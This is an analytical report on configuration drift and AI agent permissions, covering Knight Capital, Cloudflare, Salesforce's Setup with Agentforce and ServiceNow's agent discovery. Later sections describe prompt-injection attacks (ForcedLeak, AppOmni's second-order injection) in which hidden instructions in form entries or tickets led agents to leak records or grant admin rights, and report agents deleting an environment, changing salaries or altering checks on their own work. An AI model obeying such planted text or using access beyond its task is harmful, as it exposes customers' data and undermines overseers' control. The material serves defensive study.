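People who check what a setting does usually rely on a record of how the system should work, such as a manual, a diagram or an old approval. *Configuration drift* occurs when a system's real settings gradually depart from the documented or intended ones. In *Configuration Drift*, an early article on the subject, Morris (2012) describes how servers that start out the same become increasingly different as people adjust them one at a time.

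Configuration drift contributed to a trading loss of more than $460 million at Knight Capital in 2012. A closely related problem, a change that broke an old assumption, took down much of Cloudflare's network in 2025. Neither case involved an AI agent or an attacker.

### How drift arises

Many companies now describe their servers, networks and access rules in text files, and a tool creates or changes the real systems to match. This practice, known as *infrastructure as code*, makes drift easier to define, because any difference between the running system and the files counts as drift.

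Partial updates are one cause of configuration drift. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fault in the tool or the cloud service can leave a new machine without its security rules, or apply a permission to only some of the services that need it. Sometimes no error message appears.

Emergency changes can also cause drift. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider. Engineers there bypass the infrastructure-as-code files when they have to fix an urgent failure, tune performance or track down a bug, because pressing a button is faster than editing a file and deploying it. The system drifts if nobody copies the change back into the files.

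People sometimes make a temporary exception and forget to undo it. After the Cloudflare outage, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether anyone had set up new services or accounts "just for now" and whether these had become permanent. An exception can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone, as when a web address expired but remained on a list of trusted addresses for Salesforce's agents.

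The wholesaler's address agent might have got its broad permissions this way. Perhaps a single field wouldn't save, so an administrator opened up the whole buyer record, planning to restrict it again the next day. A year later, the agent still has that access, although the documentation lists only 12 fields.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in the country's listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong in the program that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges. For each customer order, the program sent out smaller orders until it had bought or sold the full amount.

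The program contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. This had no effect at the time, because nothing was using the feature.

In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse its *flag*, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on. On July 27, Knight began installing the code on eight servers, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

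On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short. Knight lost over $460 million.

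Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Later, while trying to stop the flood of orders, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so the flag began activating it there too.

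According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the 2012 accident. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticized Knight's response to an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then fixed that system without considering whether others could fail in similar ways.

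The system could still run Power Peg, although most staff had probably forgotten that it existed. The missed server was the immediate cause of the loss, but it would have done far less harm if Knight had deleted the old code in 2003 or given the new feature its own flag.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking unwanted traffic. It published a detailed account of the outage on the day it happened (Cloudflare, 2025).

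One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request to a website comes from a person or a bot. The model works from a list of *features*, which are traits of a request that help tell the two apart. Every five minutes, a program rebuilt the file containing this list and sent it to the whole network. To find out which features to include, the program asked a database for the columns of a particular table, so it was reading the database's schema at run time, as many agents do. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that used it had reserved memory for at most 200.

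Users of the database queried one set of tables, which drew on underlying tables spread across many machines. This gave users indirect access to the underlying tables, but the schema they saw didn't list those tables. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions to make this access explicit, so that the database could apply limits to each user separately. Cloudflare meant the change to improve security and reliability.

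The change also made the underlying tables visible in the schema. The program's query named the table but not the layer, because its programmers had assumed that only one layer would be visible. The query now returned columns from both layers, and the duplicates pushed the feature file over its limit of 200 features. Cloudflare says both that the file doubled in size and that the number of rows more than doubled. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, and Cloudflare does not explain how the file exceeded 200.

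The software had no way to handle a file that was too large, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:20 to 11:28 | Errors begin on customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing software, which reduces the impact |
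| 14:24 | Engineers stop the production of new feature files |
| 14:30 | An older file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally again |

The cause was hard to find, partly because the permission change reached the database's machines gradually. Each new file was good or bad depending on which machine had answered the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, and this seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time.

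Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but it gave every request a score of zero, which marked the request as a likely bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real people.

Nobody had edited the program that built the file, but its behavior changed because permission metadata had changed. The program could already reach the underlying tables indirectly, so it gained no access to new data, but it could now read more of the schema. A query that specified the database would have returned the same columns as before, much as a list of allowed fields stays the same when someone adds a new field.

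### How an agent's power can change

The same kind of change can affect an agent that reads its schema. Suppose the wholesaler's IT staff make an archive of old buyer records visible to all internal programs. The address agent's model, instructions and tools have not changed, but the schema now shows two postcode fields for each buyer. The agent might correct the wrong one or both, altering records that the business has to preserve.

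Cloudflare's program could only copy the extra columns into a file. An agent chooses what to do with what it finds, so the effects of a permission change are harder to predict. But an agent might also notice that a list had suddenly doubled and ask someone about it, which the program could not do.

It would be unwise to rely on this, because an unexpected result can mean either that the system has changed or that a tool has failed. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested agents on faults in a simulated cloud system and made some of the tools return nothing without reporting an error. With one such tool, an ordinary agent's success rate fell from 50% to 40% when it had to detect a fault, and from 22% to 11% when it had to locate one. Their own system, RIVA, must check each question with at least two different tools before drawing a conclusion. Across all tasks with faulty tools, it succeeded 50% of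 the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary agent. Today's best models would probably do better than the open-weight model used in these tests. But a second tool would not have helped at Cloudflare, where the database returned accurate results and the mistake was an assumption about those results built into the program.

Like the wholesaler's credit hold, Knight's flag had an effect that depended entirely on the programs that read it. It had one effect on seven servers and a different, disastrous one on the eighth. An agent with permission to set such a flag could gain or lose authority whenever someone updated, or failed to update, one of those programs.

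An agent can also inherit configuration drift from the person it works for. In December 2025, Amazon engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to change a system in its cloud business, AWS. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes reports that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to an outage. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes a spokesperson who blamed misconfigured access controls. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, according to a company statement reported by TechTarget.

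Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary tool with those permissions could have done the same damage. But "broader than expected" means the real permissions differed from what people believed they were. An agent looking for a way to finish a task seems more likely to use excessive permissions than an employee, who may have them for years without using them.

### Agents that change infrastructure

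Agents now also make many of the changes that can lead to drift. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 GitHub *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, that altered infrastructure files. Agents wrote fewer than 100 of these a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, more than a fifth of that month's total. Developers submitted most of the agents' pull requests under their own names, and only traces in the project's history revealed the agent.

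The study does not show that agents are more careless than people. An estimated 14.2% of the pull requests that developers submitted for agents broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.8% of those by humans, but this difference could be due to chance. Agents and humans introduced wasteful designs equally often, in about 10% of cases. The most common flaw in both groups was failing to use shared storage for the tool's record of what it had created. That makes drift harder to find, because colleagues may have no reliable record to compare with the real system.

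The volume is a concern even if agents are no worse than people. At the human rate, 8,000 pull requests a month would include almost 800 that broaden permissions, and somebody has to decide whether each one is justified.

Agents' changes to infrastructure are often accepted with no sign that anyone else reviewed them. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied pull requests from June and July 2025 that maintainers had accepted. Between 43% and 56% of those in which an agent changed both an application and its infrastructure went through without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically in about half an hour. The figure was 19% in a small comparison group of similar changes by humans. Some maintainers may have read the agents' changes without commenting, and practices may have improved since mid-2025. Still, almost three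 quarters or more of these changes affected the automatic procedures that test and release software, so an agent may sometimes have altered the checks on its own work.

Pull requests at least leave a record. If an agent edits the configuration files and a tool applies them, the system still matches the files, although the files may no longer match what anyone intended. An agent that changes a live system directly, as engineers do in an emergency, can also make the system differ from the files. Studies of pull requests don't count these direct changes, so they probably underestimate how much agents contribute to drift.

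### Detecting drift

In *drift detection*, a tool compares a system's current settings with a record of the intended ones and lists the differences. An engineer can then correct the system or update the record. The ITL Bulletin (2011) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology summarizes guidance that recommends this kind of monitoring, with an "approved baseline" as the record.

Such a check would have worked well at Knight before August 1, because all eight servers were clearly supposed to have the new code and one did not. But after Knight removed the new code from the other seven, all eight again had the old feature. A tool that compared the servers with one another, or with the previous approved version, could have found no drift while the losses grew.

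Drift detection would have been even less useful at Cloudflare. The company intended the new permissions, so the database was moving towards its approved state. The change made an assumption in an old query false, and a tool cannot check a system against an assumption that nobody has written down.

Records also have gaps. Morris notes that most teams automate only the most important parts of a server, because describing everything takes too much work. His other remedy is to rebuild servers often, before they drift. Yang and colleagues point out that infrastructure tools can detect changes to resources they manage, but not resources that someone created separately. If an agent set up a new account for itself outside the files, the usual comparison would miss it. Tools that scan an entire cloud system can find such additions, but scanning is slow and expensive. Monitoring everything also turns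 up many harmless differences. Red Hat's *Managing Configuration Drift*, a guide to a tool that can track any change to any file, says that a core question is which changes matter.

Correcting drift can do harm if the record is out of date. If an engineer closes a security hole in an emergency and doesn't update the record, the tool may treat the repair as drift and reopen the hole the next time it runs.

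Yang and colleagues try to solve this with an agent called NSync. It reads the cloud provider's logs, which include changes made outside the files, works out what the engineers were trying to do and edits the files to match. In 372 test cases, it produced a correct update within three attempts 97% of the time, compared with 71% for a standard agent. On a single attempt, NSync succeeded 80% of the time.

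NSync should save engineers a lot of work, but it relies on the logged changes being good. If an agent had given itself too much access, the log would show that the permissions were changed successfully, and NSync might add the new access to the official record. Later checks would then find nothing wrong. A person should probably approve any change to permissions before it is added to the record, and that person needs to know what the agent is for.

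Cloudflare's own remedies depend less on a record of what people intended. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan that followed a second outage on December 5, explains that the company released new software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. By May 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the company had a system that releases most configuration changes gradually, watches for problems and reverses a change that causes them. If software receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the last one that worked. Cloudflare has also written down its engineering rules, and AI reviewers flag code that seems to break them for a person to review again.

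Gradual release protects well against changes that cause visible failures. It works less well for changes that give an agent more power, because an agent with too much access may produce no errors and may even finish more of its tasks. To notice the change, the wholesaler would need a list of what the address agent should be able to do and a regular test of what it can do, including whether it can still release a shipment.

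## Salesforce agents that read and edit the data model

Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce and adapt it with their own fields, permissions and workflows. Administrators do this in Setup, an area with more than 1,200 pages, according to Doroftei's *Setup With Agentforce Generally Available*. They can now also ask an AI agent, Setup with Agentforce, to do much of this work, and changing metadata is one of its main purposes. Salesforce's *Introducing Setup Powered by Agentforce* announced a public test for December 2025. *Setup with Agentforce Is Now Generally Available* (2026) announced the full release in May, earlier than planned because customers were enthusiastic.

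### What the agent can read and change

Salesforce calls a table an *object* and a workflow a *flow*. A *permission set* is a bundle of permissions that an administrator can assign to many users, and a *sharing rule* gives a group of users access to certain records. *Introducing Setup with Agentforce* and *Get Started with Setup with Agentforce* list what the agent can do, and *Get to Know Setup with Agentforce* gives sample requests.

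| | What the agent can look up | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Which users are active, or have a certain permission | Copy or freeze an account, reset a password |
| **Permissions** | Whether a user can edit a field, and why | Create, edit and assign permission sets |
| **Record sharing** | Why a user cannot see a record | Change the default access, add a sharing rule |
| **Data model** | Existing objects and fields that would meet a need | Create custom objects and fields |
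| **Flows** | What a flow does and which fields it uses | Create and manage flows |

A company has to turn the feature on, and an administrator then gives each person permission to use it. The agent works under the permissions of the person using it, so someone who can't create a field in Salesforce can't get the agent to create one. This limits junior staff. But the product is meant for administrators, who usually have very broad permissions, and the agent can use those permissions in every task it can perform.

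### Which changes need approval

Salesforce states on its *Setup with Agentforce* product page that an administrator must approve all changes. In *Manage User Access*, one of the company's training exercises, the agent creates a permission set, assigns it to an employee, changes the default access to a type of record, adds a sharing rule and copies a user's account. The administrator has to click "Confirm" for each change.

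In *Create an Object and Flow*, the agent shows a draft of a new object and its fields before creating them, but for a flow, the administrator confirms only a description. The agent then builds and deploys the flow before the administrator reviews it. When Doroftei tried this, the agent produced a draft flow in less than 30 seconds. A draft does not run until someone activates it, so the administrator can still catch a mistake before it runs. However, an administrator who treats the first confirmation as the real check may not look closely again.

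Other Salesforce agents have not always asked for approval. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, confirmation is a separate setting for each action. In August 2025, the company turned it on for ten standard actions, including canceling an order and resetting a password, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. Until then, some agents could apparently reset a password without confirmation. Salesforce also advised customers to require confirmation for any sensitive actions they had built themselves.

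### The case for an agent that edits metadata

A user's access to a record in Salesforce can depend on a profile, several permission sets, the user's place in the company hierarchy, sharing rules and group membership. Salesforce's *5 Use Cases To Get Started With Setup with Agentforce* gives the example of Pam and Jim, two colleagues in the same department. Pam can edit a record but Jim can't, and an administrator might need dozens of clicks and several hours to find out why. The agent compares the two users' permissions with the company's sharing rules and identifies the cause.

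This can make a system more secure as well as save time. An administrator who can't find the missing permission may give Jim a much broader one to get him working again. Knowing the exact cause makes it easier to grant only what he needs. The agent can also list everyone who has a powerful permission, such as the right to change all data. Doroftei says administrators used to run a database query to get this list. A company that can get it in seconds will probably check more often.

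Reading the schema also helps the agent avoid creating objects and fields that already exist. Doroftei asked for a new object to hold customers, and the agent recognized that Salesforce's standard object for accounts would do. Salesforce says the agent also scans for duplicate fields. Duplicates cause trouble for years, because staff update one copy and not the other, and reports then show conflicting data.

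The agent can also explain flows and formulas a previous administrator left, so the current administrator can understand them before making changes. Salesforce's audit trail records the agent's changes, and Doroftei found that a new column identifies the agent responsible. Salesforce also advertises a separate security agent that it says catches configuration drift.

Without an agent, a busy administrator would often make the same changes by hand, with nobody checking them. An agent that drafts changes and a person who reviews them may well make fewer mistakes in routine work.

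### What a reviewer can see

Approval works well for catching mistakes that are visible in a draft. When Doroftei asked for an object to hold locations, the agent proposed a name field that Salesforce already provides and two contact fields where one would have been better. An administrator who notices these mistakes can ask for a new draft before the system changes.

But Doroftei has 18 Salesforce certifications. The administrator in the training exercises is new to the resort and hasn't built an object or a flow recently. Someone like that has the most to gain from the agent but is less likely to notice its mistakes.

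Some effects of a change do not appear in the draft because they depend on what people add later. The exercise on user access contains an example. The administrator approves a permission set that lets marketing coordinators edit four fields in the resort's marketing campaign records, including the campaign's type. At this point, the type is just a label. The administrator then makes campaigns private by default and approves a sharing rule that lets all the coordinators see and edit campaigns of the type "Marketing".

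The type field now affects who can see a campaign. Coordinators have the same permission to edit the field as before, but by changing it they can now hide a campaign from colleagues or reveal one that was private. No reviewer could have seen this in the draft of the permission set, because the sharing rule did not exist yet.

This is probably harmless at the resort. It would matter much more if the sharing rule opened records to an outside company, because anyone who could edit the type could then disclose a record without permission to share it.

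Likewise, in the other exercise, changing an equipment rental's status field to "Returned" starts sending guests an email once the administrator adds a flow for this.

Copying a user's account can also give the new user access they shouldn't have. In the exercise, a new coordinator gets an account copied from a colleague, Lexie Stevens, with all her access. The administrator is told to make sure the copy includes her permission sets. That check would reveal missing access, but not a temporary permission that someone had forgotten to remove from Lexie's account, which the coordinator would also get.

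Salesforce has made some of these effects easier to see. Certain permissions require others, so granting one can change several. According to Salesforce's *Jen’s Top Summer ’26 Release Features For Admins*, these changes used to happen "silently in the background", and administrators had to search the audit trail to find them. An improved page for editing profiles now lists them when an administrator saves a change. A new view also shows which profiles and permission sets give access to a given field.

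That view could have helped at the resort, but not until the administrator was adding the sharing rule. Whoever approves a new rule or flow should look up who can edit the fields it depends on. The agent could do this search and include the result in its draft.

A second person could also review changes after they are made. *Top 12 Salesforce Winter ’27 Features for Admins* (Marshall, 2026) describes a new permission that would let an auditor view the audit trail, which is the history of changes, without seeing the rest of the system's configuration in Setup.

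### Approval for outside agents

Salesforce decides when its own agent asks for confirmation. It has less control over outside agents, which can also change a company's settings through a test service that opened in July 2026. Salesforce tells administrators that agents outside its system can now access their flows, data models and security rules.

Salesforce's *Announcing the Headless 360 MCP Server Beta* (2026) describes a service that uses the Model Context Protocol to offer agents only four tools. Salesforce has thousands of features, and a model would waste a lot of time reading a description of each one. The first tool searches for operations that match a request, and the second returns the details of an operation, including the steps it requires. The third runs an operation, and the fourth runs only those that read information. An agent can discover an operation mid-task and use it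 immediately.

The service started with about 100 operations, mostly for administrators, and Salesforce is preparing thousands more. According to the technical documentation, *Headless 360 MCP Server (Beta)*, agents can already create users, assign permission sets and install code that runs when a record changes. To add more operations, Salesforce built a program that scans Setup for features that other software cannot yet reach and generates connections to them, which Salesforce teams then review. Agents will therefore be able to change some settings that once required a person at a screen.

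An outside agent also works with the signed-in user's permissions. Salesforce points out that this lets a company trace each action to a person, which would be harder if the agent used a shared account. But whether a person approves each change depends on the client software. Salesforce recommends setting the client to ask before it changes configuration or data, particularly if the user is an administrator, and trying configuration changes in a test system first. Both precautions are sensible, but users decide whether to take them.

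Having so few tools can make it harder to choose which ones to run without approval. The tool that logs phone calls also assigns permission sets. A user who gets tired of approving call logs might let that tool run freely, and would then no longer be asked about permissions or any operations Salesforce adds to the tool later. Users can at least let the read-only tool run without approval and keep the check on the other one. It would be safer if clients let users set approval separately for each operation.

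### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The flaw affected agents that handle information about potential customers. The attack did not require these agents to have any power over metadata.

SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how an attacker could hide instructions in an entry submitted through a business's website form for potential customers. Salesforce stores these entries with the company's other records. When an employee later asked an agent to process the entry, the agent could follow the hidden instructions and collect other customers' data. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) quotes Noma's explanation that the model could not distinguish legitimate data from malicious instructions.

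The attacker also needed a way to get the data out. Salesforce's system could send information to a list of trusted web addresses, but the registration of one address had expired. An attacker could have bought that address and received the stolen data there. Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce, quotes Noma's warning that an expired address "retains its trusted status" even when an attacker controls it. SecurityWeek notes that the theft would have had a good chance of going undetected because the address was still trusted. Noma demonstrated the attack, and Salesforce closed this route before Noma made the attack public.

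The ForcedLeak flaw affected organizations that had turned on Salesforce's web forms for potential customers, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fix to September 8 and publication to September 25. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

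Salesforce took back the expired address and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators had to add any outside addresses their agents needed. Each address they add is trusted throughout their company's Salesforce system, not just for the agent that needed it. Administrators can also use a wildcard to approve many related addresses at once.

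The fix closed the route that Noma had found, but addresses on a customer's own list can expire too. Whether it is safe to send data to an address depends on who owns it, and the owner can change without any change to the list. Somebody therefore has to check regularly that each address still belongs to the organization the company meant to trust.

The fix did not remove the underlying weakness to prompt injection. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded new flaws that Capsule Security had found in agents from Salesforce and Microsoft. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the Salesforce attack again began with text in a public form, but this time the agent could send the data by email. A list of trusted web addresses would probably not have prevented that. Both companies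 have since fixed the flaws.

### Designed powers and forgotten settings

Setup with Agentforce has much more power over metadata than the ForcedLeak attack required. But Salesforce publishes a list of what the agent can do, a company has to turn it on, and a person confirms its changes. A company can consider all this before deciding whether to use the agent and who should have access.

With ForcedLeak, an agent's authority could grow because someone let the registration of a trusted address lapse. The address's new owner could receive whatever the agent sent there, even if the agent's permissions and the list of trusted addresses stayed the same. Salesforce's customers had no change to approve or to record in their audit trails. Drift detection that compared the list with an approved copy would have found no difference.

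Requiring approval for every change would therefore not have prevented this problem. A company also has to review settings that nobody has touched for years, a tedious job that people tend to put off. An agent could do much of it, for example by checking the trusted addresses every week and reporting any whose registration had expired or changed hands. It would need permission to read the list and look up the registrations, but not to edit anything, because an administrator could remove the unsafe addresses.

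## ServiceNow agents that find and call one another

ServiceNow sells software that organizations use to handle internal requests, such as a report of a broken laptop or a question about holiday pay. Each request becomes a *ticket*, a record that staff and programs update until the request is resolved. The company's AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can read tickets, edit records and send emails.

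ServiceNow's agents can call on one another. A list of one agent's powers, like the one Salesforce publishes for its setup agent, doesn't cover what that agent can get other agents to do. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how a person with very few rights could exploit this.

### How the agents find one another

ServiceNow's agents work under an *orchestrator*, a program that plans a job and divides it among them. *ServiceNow on Orchestrating a Symphony of AI Agents* (Vartabedian, 2025) reports an explanation of the design by ServiceNow executive Dorit Zilbershot. When a company hires someone, one agent creates the employee's record, another assigns a laptop and a third sets up the paycheck. The orchestrator has information about all the agents, but they have none about one another. Zilbershot said each kind of job would have its own orchestrator and set of agents, so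 that hiring an employee could not accidentally change a customer's record.

AppOmni describes a looser arrangement called *agent discovery*, which lets agents work together even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, the orchestrator searches for the most suitable colleague and passes the work on. This is a form of introspection, although the orchestrator does the searching for the agents. It requires three things:

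- The language model behind the agents supports discovery.
- The agents belong to the same team.
- The agents are marked as "discoverable".

All three conditions held by default. Both models that customers could choose supported discovery. When an administrator published agents to the same channel, such as the company's chat assistant, the platform grouped them in one team and marked each as discoverable. AppOmni says this often happened without users realizing it.

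The word "discoverable" may have misled administrators. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* says that the system invokes a discoverable agent when the agent matches what a user says. An administrator who read that would probably assume that employees, rather than other agents, would find the agent.

Discovery is useful because nobody can predict every combination of steps that a ticket will need, and building a workflow for each would take a lot of work. It remains part of the design. ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes agents that turn to the orchestrator when they run into difficulty.

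### AppOmni's test

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, published several agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One was a standard ServiceNow agent that reads and summarizes tickets about IT problems. Another standard agent could read, create and update records in many tables. Costello also set up a user who could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's.

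Acting as that user, Costello submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for an agent. When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, the agent followed those instructions, and the orchestrator brought in the more capable agent. That second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them.

AppOmni calls this *second-order prompt injection*, because the attacker leaves text for the agent to read while it works for someone else, and never talks to it directly. The ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's agents also began this way but didn't need a second agent. In other tests, AppOmni got ServiceNow's agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to email information out of the system.

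ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. *Attack What Matters*, a paper by ServiceNow researchers, acknowledges that language models are vulnerable to such attacks.

### Whose rights the agents used

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent runs by default with the rights of whoever invoked it. In AppOmni's test, the agent ran with the administrator's rights, although the instructions came from the user who had written the ticket.

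| Step | Whose rights applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user tries to open the restricted ticket | The user's | Refused |
| The user submits a new ticket | The user's | Allowed |
| The administrator asks the first agent to handle it | The administrator's | Allowed |
| The task passes to the second agent | The administrator's | Allowed |
| The second agent copies the restricted text | The administrator's | Allowed |
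| The user opens their own ticket, which now contains the text | The user's | Allowed |

When one agent calls another, the system checks whether the identity the first agent is using may invoke the second. Both agents were using the administrator's identity, so the check succeeded. All the access checks worked as designed, but none took into account who had written the instructions. The second agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

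As with Salesforce's setup agent, this arrangement limits what junior staff can do through an agent. But it also makes the agent's authority depend on who is using it. If a clerk without access to the restricted ticket had asked the agent to handle the new one, the copying would have failed. An attacker can leave the text in place until someone with more rights asks the agent to handle that ticket.

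A company can instead give an agent its own account with a fixed set of roles. If the account has few roles, the agent can do little damage even when an administrator is using the agent. However, ServiceNow suggests such accounts mainly for agents that need more rights than the people using them. An employee with few rights could then trigger actions they couldn't take themselves, and an attacker wouldn't need to wait for an administrator to use the agent.

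In December 2025, ServiceNow released another control, *role masking*, which Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes in a post for customers. An administrator lists the roles that an agent may use, and the agent gets only the listed roles that the person invoking it also holds. If the person invoking the agent is an administrator with 30 roles, and two of them are on the list, the agent gets only those two. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that without this feature, agents inherit all of the user's roles, which can make privilege escalation more likely.

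Role masking could have stopped an agent from making someone an administrator, because few agents need a role that allows it. It might not have stopped the copying, because the second agent's ordinary job was to read and update records, and its list would probably have included the roles for that. The first agent's narrower list would have helped only if it also applied to agents called later. Chen says that a limit on a workflow carries over to the agents within it, but agents that find each other through discovery need not share a workflow.

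The lists can also grow. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, business units that share an agent can each add the roles they need without affecting the others' entries. An administrator who uses the agent for one unit's work may then give it access that only another unit needs.

### Intended behavior or risky defaults

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behavior was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that AppOmni found a separate flaw in October 2025 that could have let outsiders act as legitimate users. ServiceNow did fix that flaw on October 30 for most of the customers it hosts.

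Costello agrees that agent discovery worked as designed, and he finds that alarming. The Hacker News quotes his warning that the settings "are easy to overlook" and that organizations that don't examine them closely are "likely already at risk".

AppOmni has a commercial interest in this warning. Its article also advertises AgentGuard, which Costello built to monitor ServiceNow agents for suspicious behavior. But ServiceNow confirmed the behavior, so AppOmni isn't the only source for the main facts. The claim about how many organizations are at risk is less certain. The attack needs an agent that reads text from other people, a more powerful agent in the same team, tools that run without approval and a user with enough rights. AppOmni doesn't say how many customers have this combination. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted by MIT, lists the work as research on a risk, not as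 an incident. It also found no published safety evaluations or outside testing of ServiceNow's agents, so there is little other evidence.

ServiceNow is right that customers could have changed the settings. The Rails developers made the same argument in 2012, before it emerged that GitHub's experienced staff had missed the problem. ServiceNow and its customers may also have intended different things. An administrator who publishes an agent to a chat channel has decided that employees may talk to it, but may never have considered that publishing also made it available, by default, to every other agent there. It would have been safer to keep each new agent out of teams until someone added it to one, though customers would then have had more work to do before their agents could cooperate.

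### Supervision, separate teams and narrower duties

AppOmni first recommends *supervised execution*, in which a person must approve an action before a tool carries it out. It advises this for any tool that can change records or send emails, and says its attacks worked only when tools ran without approval. It also warns about a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. ServiceNow leaves that setting off by default.

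With supervision, the administrator in the test would have seen that an agent asked to handle one ticket was about to copy text from another. An attentive administrator would probably have refused. But one who handles dozens of tickets a day may approve the action without reading it, especially if copying information between tickets is routine.

Companies also have reasons to drop supervision over time. In 2025, Zilbershot advised them to start by letting agents read without approval and supervising everything they write, then to relax that supervision as confidence grew. This was a sensible way to start, but months of good work on ordinary tickets reveal little about what an agent will do with a malicious one. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes Paul Fipps, another ServiceNow executive, as saying that some clients "can't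 rely on humans" to keep agents in check. Microsoft (2026) also notes that agents carry out sequences of actions across several systems with no single person approving each step.

The second recommendation is to divide agents into teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. This is close to the separation Zilbershot described. An agent that summarizes tickets could still be tricked by a malicious ticket, but it couldn't reach an agent that edits records.

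Splitting agents into smaller teams can help by reducing the number of possible calls between them. In a team of 10, each agent can call nine others, making 90 possible calls. Two teams of five reduce the total to 40, and five teams of two reduce it to 10. ServiceNow's documentation gives 8 to 10 agents as the ideal number for a workflow, so a team of 10 is not unusually large. But smaller teams will get stuck more often, and each time an administrator might be tempted to add another agent.

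Giving each agent in a team narrower duties limits what an attacker can do. The second agent in AppOmni's test could update many kinds of records. If a company replaced it with an agent that could only change a ticket's category, an attacker who reached that agent could do much less.

Monitoring can catch some of what gets through. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agents used, since an agent that was supposed to summarize a ticket has little reason to edit another. Fortune (2026) reports that ServiceNow has included its own monitoring product, AI Control Tower, in all of its packages since May. The product finds a company's agents, rates their risk and enforces least privilege. According to another Fortune (2026) report, at the same conference ServiceNow demonstrated a button that revokes an agent's permissions and traces what it has done. In AppOmni's test,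 the copying would probably have been over before anyone could press the button, but the trace would have shown which records to check.

### The salary test

In an internal security test in 2025, ServiceNow's own staff also talked an agent into changing employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that chief technology officer Pat Casey described the case in an interview with Analytics India Magazine. ServiceNow had built the agent for routine human-resources requests, but it had access to a function that could write to the salary database. The agent wasn't supposed to use that function, but nothing prevented it from doing so.

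According to Cross, Casey concluded that the problem was what the agent was permitted to do. This seems right, since instructions alone were not enough to limit the agent, as with the wholesaler's address agent.

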